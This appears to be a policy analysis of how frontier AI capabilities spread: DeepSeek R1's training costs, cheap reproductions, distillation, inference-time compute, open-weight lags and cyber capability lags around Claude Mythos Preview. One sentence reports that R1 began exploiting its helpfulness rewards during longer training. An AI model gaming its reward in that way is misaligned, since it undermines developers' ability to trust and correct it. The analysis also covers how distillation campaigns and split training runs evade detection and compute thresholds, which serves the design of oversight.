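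DeepSeek started from V3-Base, the version of V3 that had been through pre-training but not post-training. It first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. Give the model a question with an answer that a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem or a programming task.
2. Have it write 16 separate answers.
3. Reward each answer for being correct and for following the required format.
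4. Compare each reward with the average for the 16 answers, and divide the difference by their standard deviation.
5. Adjust the model so that the better answers become more likely and the worse ones less likely, while limiting how far it can change at once.

If four of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets a value of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training favours whatever reasoning the four correct answers had in common.

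If all 16 answers are wrong, their rewards are the same and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem, so the method works only when the base model already succeeds sometimes. At the start of training, V3-Base already solved 15.6% of the problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. By the end, R1-Zero solved 77.9%. When DeepSeek took the most common of many answers to each problem, the score rose to 86.7%.

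Training took 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, and the model answered each question many times, writing more than five million answers in total. The answers got longer as the model learned, without examples from DeepSeek, to check its work and try other approaches.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model in four further stages, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) also summarises:

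1. It trained V3-Base on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems again, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It had the resulting model write many solutions, kept the good ones, and added other material such as writing tasks. Training on these roughly 800,000 examples restored the model's general abilities.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps. Only the last 400 included rewards for helpful and harmless answers, because the model began to exploit those rewards when training went on for longer.

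R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam, against 79.2% for o1, and the two were also close on programming competitions. But o1 scored higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at about 76% to R1's 72%, and it led by a much wider margin on short factual questions. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, calls R1's reasoning "on par" with o1's, which is fair for mathematics and programming but too generous for science and factual questions.

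### What the $294,000 covers

DeepSeek gave the cost of R1 in the version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025:

| Part of the work | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Producing training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The $294,000 is the cost of turning V3-Base into R1. A developer without V3-Base would also have to pay to train it, which brings the chip rental for the two projects to about $5.9 million. Reinforcement learning accounts for about 5% of that total. The $294,000 also leaves out the cost of DeepSeek's staff and its preparatory experiments with smaller models.

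The CNAS figures suggest that such a project costs a frontier developer two to five times as much as the final runs alone. At that ratio, R1 would have cost about $12 million to $29 million. This estimate is rough, and DeepSeek may have needed fewer experiments than a leading company. Even so, a government that used the $294,000 figure to judge whether a small group could build R1 from scratch would underestimate the cost by a factor of at least 20.

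### Whether DeepSeek was ahead of the trend

The estimated rate depends heavily on which model V3 is compared with. *LLMs4All* compares V3's $5.6 million cost with an estimated $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. That implies that the cost fell about 3.5- to 5-fold a year, or somewhat more after accounting for V3's better performance. A comparison with Llama 3.1 405B gives a much faster rate. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train that model, and five months later V3 did better on most tests with less than a tenth of the compute. At that pace, the compute required would fall more than 300-fold in a year.

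The second comparison probably reflects Llama's inefficiency, which Shah also pointed out, more than progress in those five months. A comparison with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be more useful, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the training compute for these models.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, assumed that costs fall about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have become three to four times cheaper by the time V3 appeared. He judged V3 to be somewhat weaker, which would cut the cost by about another factor of two, so a cost around eight times lower than that of the American models would have been normal. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for stricter export controls, but he had access to the costs of one of the models in question. If he is right, V3 was close to the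 existing trend and was notable mainly because the company that reached that point was Chinese.

R1's place on the trend is harder to determine because OpenAI has not published the compute for o1 either, so we don't know how much compute R1 saved. Amodei argued that the delay was short because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new and everyone was still spending little on it, so several companies could make large gains cheaply at the same time. He expected this to end as the leaders spent more. The seven weeks between o1 and R1 are therefore a poor basis for predicting how long a later capability will remain exclusive, particularly if it depends on a very large amount of reinforcement learning.

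### The dispute over OpenAI's outputs

In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek used the outputs of OpenAI's models for distillation. OpenAI's terms of service forbid this for competing products. OpenAI did not publish the evidence at the time.

During the review of its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It said V3-Base was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained text written by OpenAI's models. V3-Base might therefore have learned from those models indirectly, but DeepSeek said it had not added such text on purpose.

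Outsiders can't settle this without the training data. OpenAI's o1 did not show users its full reasoning, so DeepSeek is less likely to have copied that reasoning directly, but it could have used other outputs. The reinforcement learning clearly works without such outputs, since other groups soon repeated it on a small scale. It remains uncertain whether V3-Base would have been as good without any text from stronger models. If not, a developer cut off from such text might need more compute than DeepSeek did.

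### Reproductions for less than $5,000

Around the time of R1's release, several groups published small reasoning models that cost very little to train. One of them, Sky-T1, came out ten days before R1. NovaSky, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, presented it in *Sky-T1: Train your own O1 preview model within $450* (2025). The group trained Alibaba's free Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 worked solutions from another Alibaba model, QwQ-32B-Preview, which could already reason. The training took 19 hours on eight H100s.

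Sky-T1 scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, against 40% for o1-preview, a difference of one problem out of 30. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, Sky-T1 was far behind, with about 57% against 75%.

Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, needed even less. They trained the same Qwen model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning written by Google's Gemini Thinking Experimental. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost about $20 at late-2026 rental prices. The model beat o1-preview on competition mathematics but not on GPQA Diamond. They had selected the questions from a collection of about 59,000. Training on the whole collection would have taken 394 chip-hours and brought little improvement.

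The $20 covers only the final step of training s1. Alibaba had already trained the underlying 32-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same rental price and normal chip speeds, that would cost around $7 million, about 350,000 times as much as the final step. This estimate excludes the cost of developing Gemini.

TinyZero, from Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley, did not train on a stronger model's reasoning. The group applied the R1-Zero method to small Qwen base models for a stated cost of under $30 and published the results four days after R1's release. A model with three billion parameters learned to check its answers and search for alternatives, but the group had trained it on narrow exercises, such as combining a few given numbers to reach a target. TinyZero reproduced the method but not R1's abilities, and the base model would still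 have cost about $700,000 to train.

DeepScaleR combined both approaches. The Agentica project, also at Berkeley, started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's solutions, then continued with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 mathematics problems. This raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 28.8% to 43.1%, slightly above o1-preview. The additional training took 3,800 A100-hours and cost about $4,500. Agentica estimated that applying DeepSeek's full procedure directly would have taken at least 70,000 A100-hours, even for such a small model. It avoided most of that compute by limiting the model to short answers at first and allowing longer ones later in training.

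DeepSeek published R1's weights and described its method, but did not release its training data or code. Hugging Face's Open-R1 project set out to rebuild these in public. It used R1 to write hundreds of thousands of solutions and released them, so other groups could train on them without generating their own. By May 2025 the project had a seven-billion-parameter model that roughly matched the one DeepSeek had distilled from R1 at that size. It had not reproduced R1 itself, which is almost a hundred times larger.

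### What each price includes

| Reproduction | What it matched, and after how long | Starting materials | Stated compute or cost | What it did not match or pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat, January 2026 | GPT-2's test score, after 7 years | Public data and methods | 24 H100-hours, $73 | Experiments, other people's research |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen2.5-72B, after 7.5 months | Alibaba's own models, data and methods | 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP | Larger models that helped to train it |
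| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o on many tests, after 7 months | DeepSeek's earlier research and an R1-series model | 2.8 million H800-hours, $5.6 million | Some factual knowledge; experiments, staff |
| DeepSeek-R1 | o1 in mathematics and programming, after 7 weeks | V3-Base | 147,000 H800-hours, $294,000 | Factual knowledge; the base model |
| Sky-T1 | o1-preview in mathematics, after 4 months | Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ's solutions | 152 H100-hours, $450 | Science questions; both Qwen models |
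| s1 | o1-preview in mathematics, after 4.5 months | Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini's reasoning | 7 H100-hours, about $20 | Science questions; Qwen and Gemini |
| TinyZero | R1-Zero's method, after 4 days | Qwen2.5-3B | Under $30 | General reasoning; the base model |
| DeepScaleR | o1-preview on AIME, after 5 months | A small model distilled from R1 | 3,800 A100-hours, $4,500 | Other abilities; Qwen, V3 and R1 |
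| Open-R1 | A small model distilled from R1, after 4 months | A Qwen model and R1's solutions | No comparable total | R1 itself |

A reproduction's cost depends on what other people have already published. In early 2025, reproducing R1's abilities from scientific papers alone would have cost about $5.9 million in chip rental, plus experiments and staff. A group that started from V3-Base, which DeepSeek had released in December, would have needed about $294,000 in chip rental. Once R1's own weights were available, no training was needed, so the training cost had fallen to zero in less than a month. Nobody could have predicted that drop from a yearly rate of software progress.

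An estimate for a control should therefore begin with a dated list of the models, data and methods that the actor can already get, and then price only the missing steps. The date matters because a single new release can make that price out of date. The estimate should also include the price of building the capability without any of those models, to show how much the lower price depends on other developers' releases. For s1, the two prices were about $20 and many millions of dollars.

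## Adding the routes that a count of training compute misses

The training that turned a free Qwen model into s1 took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the EU's threshold. Counting only that step would greatly understate what s1 can do.

Distillation is one of several ways to gain capability with little counted training compute. Developers can also improve a finished model through other kinds of post-training, or let it reason for longer when it runs. Splitting a training run across many sites can hide the total compute from a regulator, though it doesn't save any.

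### How distillation saves compute

In the original form of distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a larger teacher model gives to every possible next token. Ordinary text shows only the token the writer chose, but the teacher's probabilities also show which other tokens would have been reasonable, so the student learns more from each example.

Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal the information needed for distillation in its original sense, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Outsiders instead train their own models on those models' written answers, and most people now call that distillation too.

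DistilBERT needed only 3% of BERT's training compute because BERT already existed. Epoch AI notes, in an essay with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, that a full count of distillation's compute also includes running the teacher model to produce the training material. Someone who had to train both models would therefore have needed at least 103% of BERT's training compute.

This is why distillation mostly helps followers. A developer whose largest run was 10²⁵ FLOP can use distillation to provide its existing abilities with less compute, but it generally needs someone else's stronger model to gain new ones. But Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and he credits much of Sonnet's lead to good distillation from Opus.

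The saving is probably smaller for a broad set of abilities than DistilBERT suggests. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation cuts the compute needed to approach the frontier several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The estimate rests on patchy evidence, including the small Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
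|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH, a set of competition problems easier than AIME's. But it did little better than guessing on the four-choice science questions of GPQA Diamond. A control on a narrow skill may therefore expire much sooner than one on general ability.

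### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to the House select committee on China. In passages quoted in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had accessed its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from. OpenAI also said that the employees had written code to automatically collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

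Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The companies mainly wanted Claude's skill at programming, using tools and working through long tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

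Anthropic says it identified the companies through internet addresses and account data, but outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Mahmood wrote in testimony to the same House committee that Google and xAI had made similar accusations. A White House memo followed in April.

The Chinese companies and their critics disagree about how much the outputs of American models helped them. Anthropic argues that their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, so it is wrong to treat it as proof that export controls have failed. Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported export controls.

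Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter much, given how much text developers normally use. If each of Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges had 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the two companies would together have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. The open model Olmo 3 was trained on about 20 billion tokens at the stage of post-training where such examples are most useful. Moonshot and MiniMax could therefore have improved their models considerably, but Lambert doesn't think distillation was a crucial factor.

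His main reason is that the best reasoning models need a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Producing those attempts takes most of the compute, and another model's answers can't replace them. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, likewise argues that distilled examples give a model a quick start, but reinforcement learning then produces most of the gain. DeepSeek had already shown with R1-Zero that a model could learn to reason without such examples, though less efficiently.

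By summer 2026 Lambert thought distillation was becoming less important. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he writes that it still helps a developer enter a new field, such as advanced physics, where American models are far ahead. But a large set of good examples is only the start of post-training, and the strongest model is often not the best teacher. He also thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late for its outputs to have been used to train Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Z.AI's GLM-5.2.

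### Whether limiting outputs would slow followers

A company that withholds its best model keeps it from direct users and also prevents rivals from training on its answers, a method called distillation. Epoch AI lists such restrictions among the reasons distillation may not be enough for followers to keep up.

An upper estimate of the delay follows from the size of the saving. Suppose distillation gives a follower a fivefold saving in compute, and software progress cuts the compute needed tenfold a year. Without distillation, the follower would have to wait for progress to make up the factor of five:

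log 5 ÷ log 10 ≈ 0.7 years

That is a little over eight months. If progress were only twofold a year, the delay would be more than two years.

The real delay would probably be shorter, because followers have substitutes. The Zyphra researcher expects Chinese companies could pay experts to write examples, as American ones already do. He thinks the companies prefer using models mainly because people are slower and cost more. Companies can also train on answers from open models, and they would keep the answers they have already collected. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies more than large ones with their own data.

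Distillation is much harder to prevent when a company sells access to a model than when it withholds the model. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its requests for training data with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic has since added detection systems and stricter identity checks. Lambert thinks distillation is almost impossible to block completely as long as companies sell automated access to their best models. Anyone estimating how long a control will last should therefore assume that determined developers can distill any model on general sale, but not one that only a small approved group can use.

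### How much post-training adds

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calculates the compute-equivalent gain of improvements made after pre-training, meaning how many times as much training compute would have had the same effect. For example, Toolformer, a small model taught to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on some tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much training compute, so Toolformer's gain on those tests was more than 20.

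| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on some tests | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking it to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10× |
| Training on a stronger model's explanations | About 10 | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a second model | More than 26 on one mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200× |

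Most techniques in the survey had a gain above 5 and cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other people's experiments and don't have much confidence in any single one. Many of the gains apply only to particular tasks, and some techniques work only with large models. Developers have built most of the techniques into current products, so an estimate that starts from a 2026 model should not add their gains again.

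The figure of a tenfold gain from the first reasoning models comes from the same kind of comparison. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1 on three tests.

Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which is not certain. The score on GPQA Diamond rose from 48% to 77%, partly because o1 also reasoned for longer before it answered. On Epoch's estimate, a regulator would have seen training compute rise by less than 10%, while performance on these tests rose as much as if training compute had grown about tenfold.

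A developer's next flagship model doesn't always use more training compute than its last. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into post-training a smaller model.

This gap may narrow as developers put more compute into post-training. In 2025 the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training comes to make up most of the total, a law that counts post-training compute will cover much more of the development effort. A new technique that needs little compute could still produce another jump.

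### Replacing training with longer reasoning

A model can use extra compute at run time to write a longer chain of reasoning, or to make many attempts and keep the best one. Making more attempts helps only if the model sometimes succeeds and someone can recognise a correct answer. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

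A hundred attempts give a model about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once if its success rate is 1%, but only about a 1% chance if the rate is 0.01%. Longer reasoning therefore helps with tasks a model can almost do, but it can't replace training for tasks far beyond the model. It also can't supply facts the model never learned, unless the model can look them up.

Making many attempts is useful for finding software vulnerabilities, because a program can test whether an attack works. Checking a design for a biological weapon would require slow and dangerous laboratory work, so a thousand attempts are much less useful there.

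For a single task, the extra compute is tiny compared with a training run. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes, so an answer of 10,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A thousand such answers take 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, one five-millionth of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. A criminal group that needs one working exploit might be able to afford a thousand attempts, even though a company with millions of customers can't afford that many for every question.

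*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an illustrative, not measured, example in which a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers at once might take only 10²⁴ if the model can reason at length or try repeatedly. This hundredfold reduction in training compute is much larger than the typical gains in Davidson and colleagues' survey, so it suits a worst case better than a central estimate.

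### How fast the price of a fixed result falls

The price of running models determines which actors can afford this substitution. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined test results with the lowest available prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They measured the cost of completing a whole test, because a newer model may charge less per token but write many more tokens. They then fitted the equation

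log(price) = *a* + *b* × score + *c* × time

Here the score is on a scale that accounts for its limits of 0 and 100%, and *c* gives the change in price for a fixed score. Among the models that offered the best combinations of price and score, the price of a given score fell about five- to tenfold a year. It fell almost half as fast when the other models were included.

Some of that fall came from stronger competition and cheaper chips. To remove most of those effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which many companies can offer, and adjusted for hardware prices. The remaining fall was about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the figure for GPQA Diamond as 3.22-fold, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. The rate also varies with the level of performance, as prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA scores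 but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the best models rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because they were larger or reasoned for longer. About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending per run of the test. In its strongest setting, OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per task on the ARC-AGI puzzles. An actor who waits can get an old result for less, but matching the newest result immediately may require a large budget for running the model as well as for training it.

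More recent data make it risky to extrapolate the five- to tenfold fall. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tracks quality-adjusted prices for AI services through July 2026. Its price per completed task rises when calculated over seven-month windows and falls over thirteen-month ones. The two series start in different months, and the uncertainty range for each includes zero change. They also use a single measurement of each model's token use, from July or August 2026, so they can't show whether that use changed over the model's life.

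For the coming year, it is therefore safer to start with today's price for the task and test how much sooner the control would expire if that price fell five- or tenfold. If an attack costs $3,000 in model use, such a drop hardly matters to a group with $5 million, but it matters much more if the group needs to attack thousands of targets.

### Training across many sites

A developer can divide a training run among several data centres, each of which updates part of the model or works on part of the data. The sites must regularly exchange their changes, so slow connections can leave chips idle. Dean Ball noted in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, autumn 2024) that nearly everyone in AI would benefit from solving this problem. Large companies want to combine their data centres, universities want to pool small clusters, and Chinese developers want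 to make better use of limited chips.

In April 2026, Ansari still listed distributed training among the main threats to compute controls. Companies with several large data centres of their own are in the best position to use it. It is far less certain that an unauthorised group could combine many small, separately owned clusters for a frontier run, and there is little public data on the current scale of such efforts.

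Splitting a training run across even a few sites could make it harder to notice. At the useful speed assumed earlier for an H100, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 3,200 chips for 90 days. Ten sites would need only 320 chips each, if the connections between them caused no delay. The revoked American order also required reporting of large clusters, but only those capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s.

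Cloud companies could try to detect training from its patterns of power and network use. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised it with 95% accuracy, but only where customers did not try to disguise their work. Accuracy falls when a training run is split across several providers. Rules that require providers to identify large customers have a similar weakness, because a customer can buy a smaller amount from each provider.

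### Applying the four routes to a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP

Take a capability that would need 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP from pre-training alone, in a model that answers immediately. At a tenfold yearly decline, it would take almost six months to fall below the European threshold. With the gains assumed here, distillation, reasoning training or repeated attempts could each bring it below the threshold at once:

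| Route | Assumed gain | Training compute | What a law could count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 5× | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | The student's training and the compute used to generate its training text |
| Reasoning training | 10× | Up to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | All of it, but without giving extra weight to more effective training |
| Choosing among 100 answers | 26× | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Only the training, because the rest happens during use |
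| Training at ten sites | None | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3 × 10²⁴ per site | The whole run, if the developer reports it or inspectors can connect the sites |

These gains overlap, so an estimate should not multiply them together. Part of reasoning models' tenfold advantage comes from longer answers, and developers often use distilled examples to start the reasoning training. Ho's tenfold yearly rate also includes the average effect of post-training. An estimate that uses this rate should add a separate gain only for something new, such as access to a teacher model that earlier followers did not have.

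Post-training is the easiest of these to include in a law, and the EU and California already partly do so. Epoch AI points out that counts of post-training compute still have gaps. The usual totals omit the compute used for reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and that compute can be substantial.

For distillation, the EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data but not the compute used to train the teacher. If it also counted the teacher's full training compute, the developers of s1 would have had to include Gemini's, which they had no way of knowing, and a student project trained on a few thousand answers from a frontier model could exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold would then cover too many harmless models to be a useful filter.

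Compute used when a model runs is the hardest to include. Ansari notes that the existing thresholds don't cover it. A developer can't know before release how long its customers will let a model reason, and if the weights are open, it won't know afterwards either. Splitting a training run across sites doesn't change the total that counts under the law, but the EU and the United States have relied on developers to report that total, without an independent technical way to check it.

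## Measuring how soon comparable open weights appear

Anyone who can download a suitable model, as people could with R1, doesn't have to pay to train one. An estimate of how long a control will stay useful therefore also needs to include a forecast of when a richer developer will publish equivalent weights.

The usual basis for such a forecast is the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Measuring it takes four steps:

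1. Choose a test, and note the closed model's score and release date.
2. List the open-weight models that have taken the same test under the same conditions.
3. Find the first one that scored at least as high.
4. Count the months between the two releases.

For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It scores 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, the open model GLM-5.1 came within a tenth of a point of that score on 7 April 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed it on 20 April with 151.6. The lag behind GPT-5 was therefore almost eight and a half months.

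### The general lag

Epoch AI's own average is much shorter. It found a lag of four months for January to May 2026, and its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The average is shorter partly because it measures how long ago the frontier passed the best open model, not how long open models took to match a particular frontier model. For every day in the period, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the last date when the frontier was still no better. On 20 April 2026 the best open model was Kimi K2.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed its level on 18 November 2025, so by point scores Kimi K2.6 was five months behind the frontier. The time it took to match GPT-5 also includes the more than three months between GPT-5's release and Gemini 3 Pro's.

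The longer count is the right one for a control on a particular model, because the control starts when that model appears. Epoch AI's average is a better guide to how far behind open developers are at a typical moment.

Epoch AI also counts near ties as catching up. It recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the test scores, and an open model qualifies if it wins in at least 5% of them. Requiring the open model's main score to be higher would raise the average lag from four months to six. That two-month difference is larger than the one-month change between the two periods, so the change is weak evidence that open models are falling behind. The average gap in scores also changed little, from about 7 points to 8, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 for the later figure.

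*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, gives a third count, using the Artificial Analysis index and including only open models that beat all earlier ones. In June 2026 the newest of these, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. The shortest lag was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the longest was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. This method gives a low figure because it measures the lag only when open models have just improved, which leaves out the waits between releases. The lag also depends on the test used, because the index matches V3 with Claude 3 Opus, while DeepSeek compared V3 with GPT-4o, which would make the lag seven months.

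### The lag in cyber capabilities

The lag in the specific skill a control targets can be longer or shorter than the lag on a general index. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published measurements for cyber skills in July 2026.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI used two kinds of test. The first was 70 short tasks, each on a single skill, such as analysing a program without its source code. A technically minded beginner could do the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 usually need more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

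The second kind was a set of simulated computer networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. The main network has about 20 machines, and the attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combines results from several public cyber tests into one scale. Its estimate for GLM-5.2 agrees with AISI's short tasks:

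| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
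| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

AISI's headline range describes the best open model. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was itself behind the frontier, so V4-Pro's lag there exceeds the range.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model may also get stuck because of poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. The networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so neither test shows how a model would do against a well-protected company. AISI also did not try hard to get the best performance from the open models, so a determined user might do somewhat better.

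Other estimates are similar. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, which measures the length of hacking task a model can complete, estimates a lag of 5.7 months for the February 2026 version of GLM-5. It also found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours, or ten and a half hours when the model could use 10 million tokens on the tasks it had failed. A comparison with a tight token limit may therefore be a poor guide to what a model can do for an attacker who can let it run longer.

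There is less evidence on biology. The nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

AISI found that the cyber lag had shortened, while Epoch AI found that the general lag had grown slightly. Both findings can be true because they cover different skills and periods. But AISI's newer range comes from two models and Epoch AI's change is small, so neither trend is reliable enough to predict next year's lag. For a cyber control, 4 to 7 months is a reasonable starting estimate, unless the closed model was far more capable than others of its time.

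### Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was far ahead of other models, on 7 April 2026. It decided not to offer the model to the public because it could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Instead, Anthropic gave access to the members of Project Glasswing. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* counts eleven organisations in the main group, and thezvi reports in *Claude Mythos #2* that more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered $100 million in free use, after which the model would cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written.

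The delay was meant to let these organisations repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. SC Media reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to develop models of this class within six to twelve months, which would be between October 2026 and April 2027 if counted from the April announcement.

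Defenders seem to have used the time to find flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counts the serious flaws that 21 large organisations recorded publicly. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Some of that rise may come from more spending on searches rather than a better model, and attackers can still exploit a recorded flaw until users install the fix.

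Some doubted Anthropic's stated reason for the restriction. The Decoder cites a *Financial Times* report that the company was waiting until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. If so, the restriction could have ended for commercial reasons, regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic later sold Fable, a public model of the same class, but with strict limits on its cyber abilities.

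By August 2026, several other developers had models that they or others compared with Mythos Preview. The clearest comparison comes from ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on CAISI's version of the test.

| Date | Model | Who could use it | Comparison with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
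| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards | 40.7% on ExploitBench |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Anyone, as open weights | 21.4% on ExploitBench |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | The public, with the strongest cyber functions reserved for approved users | Higher than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, according to SC Media |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Weights held back during safety work | Z.ai claimed that it rivalled top American models |

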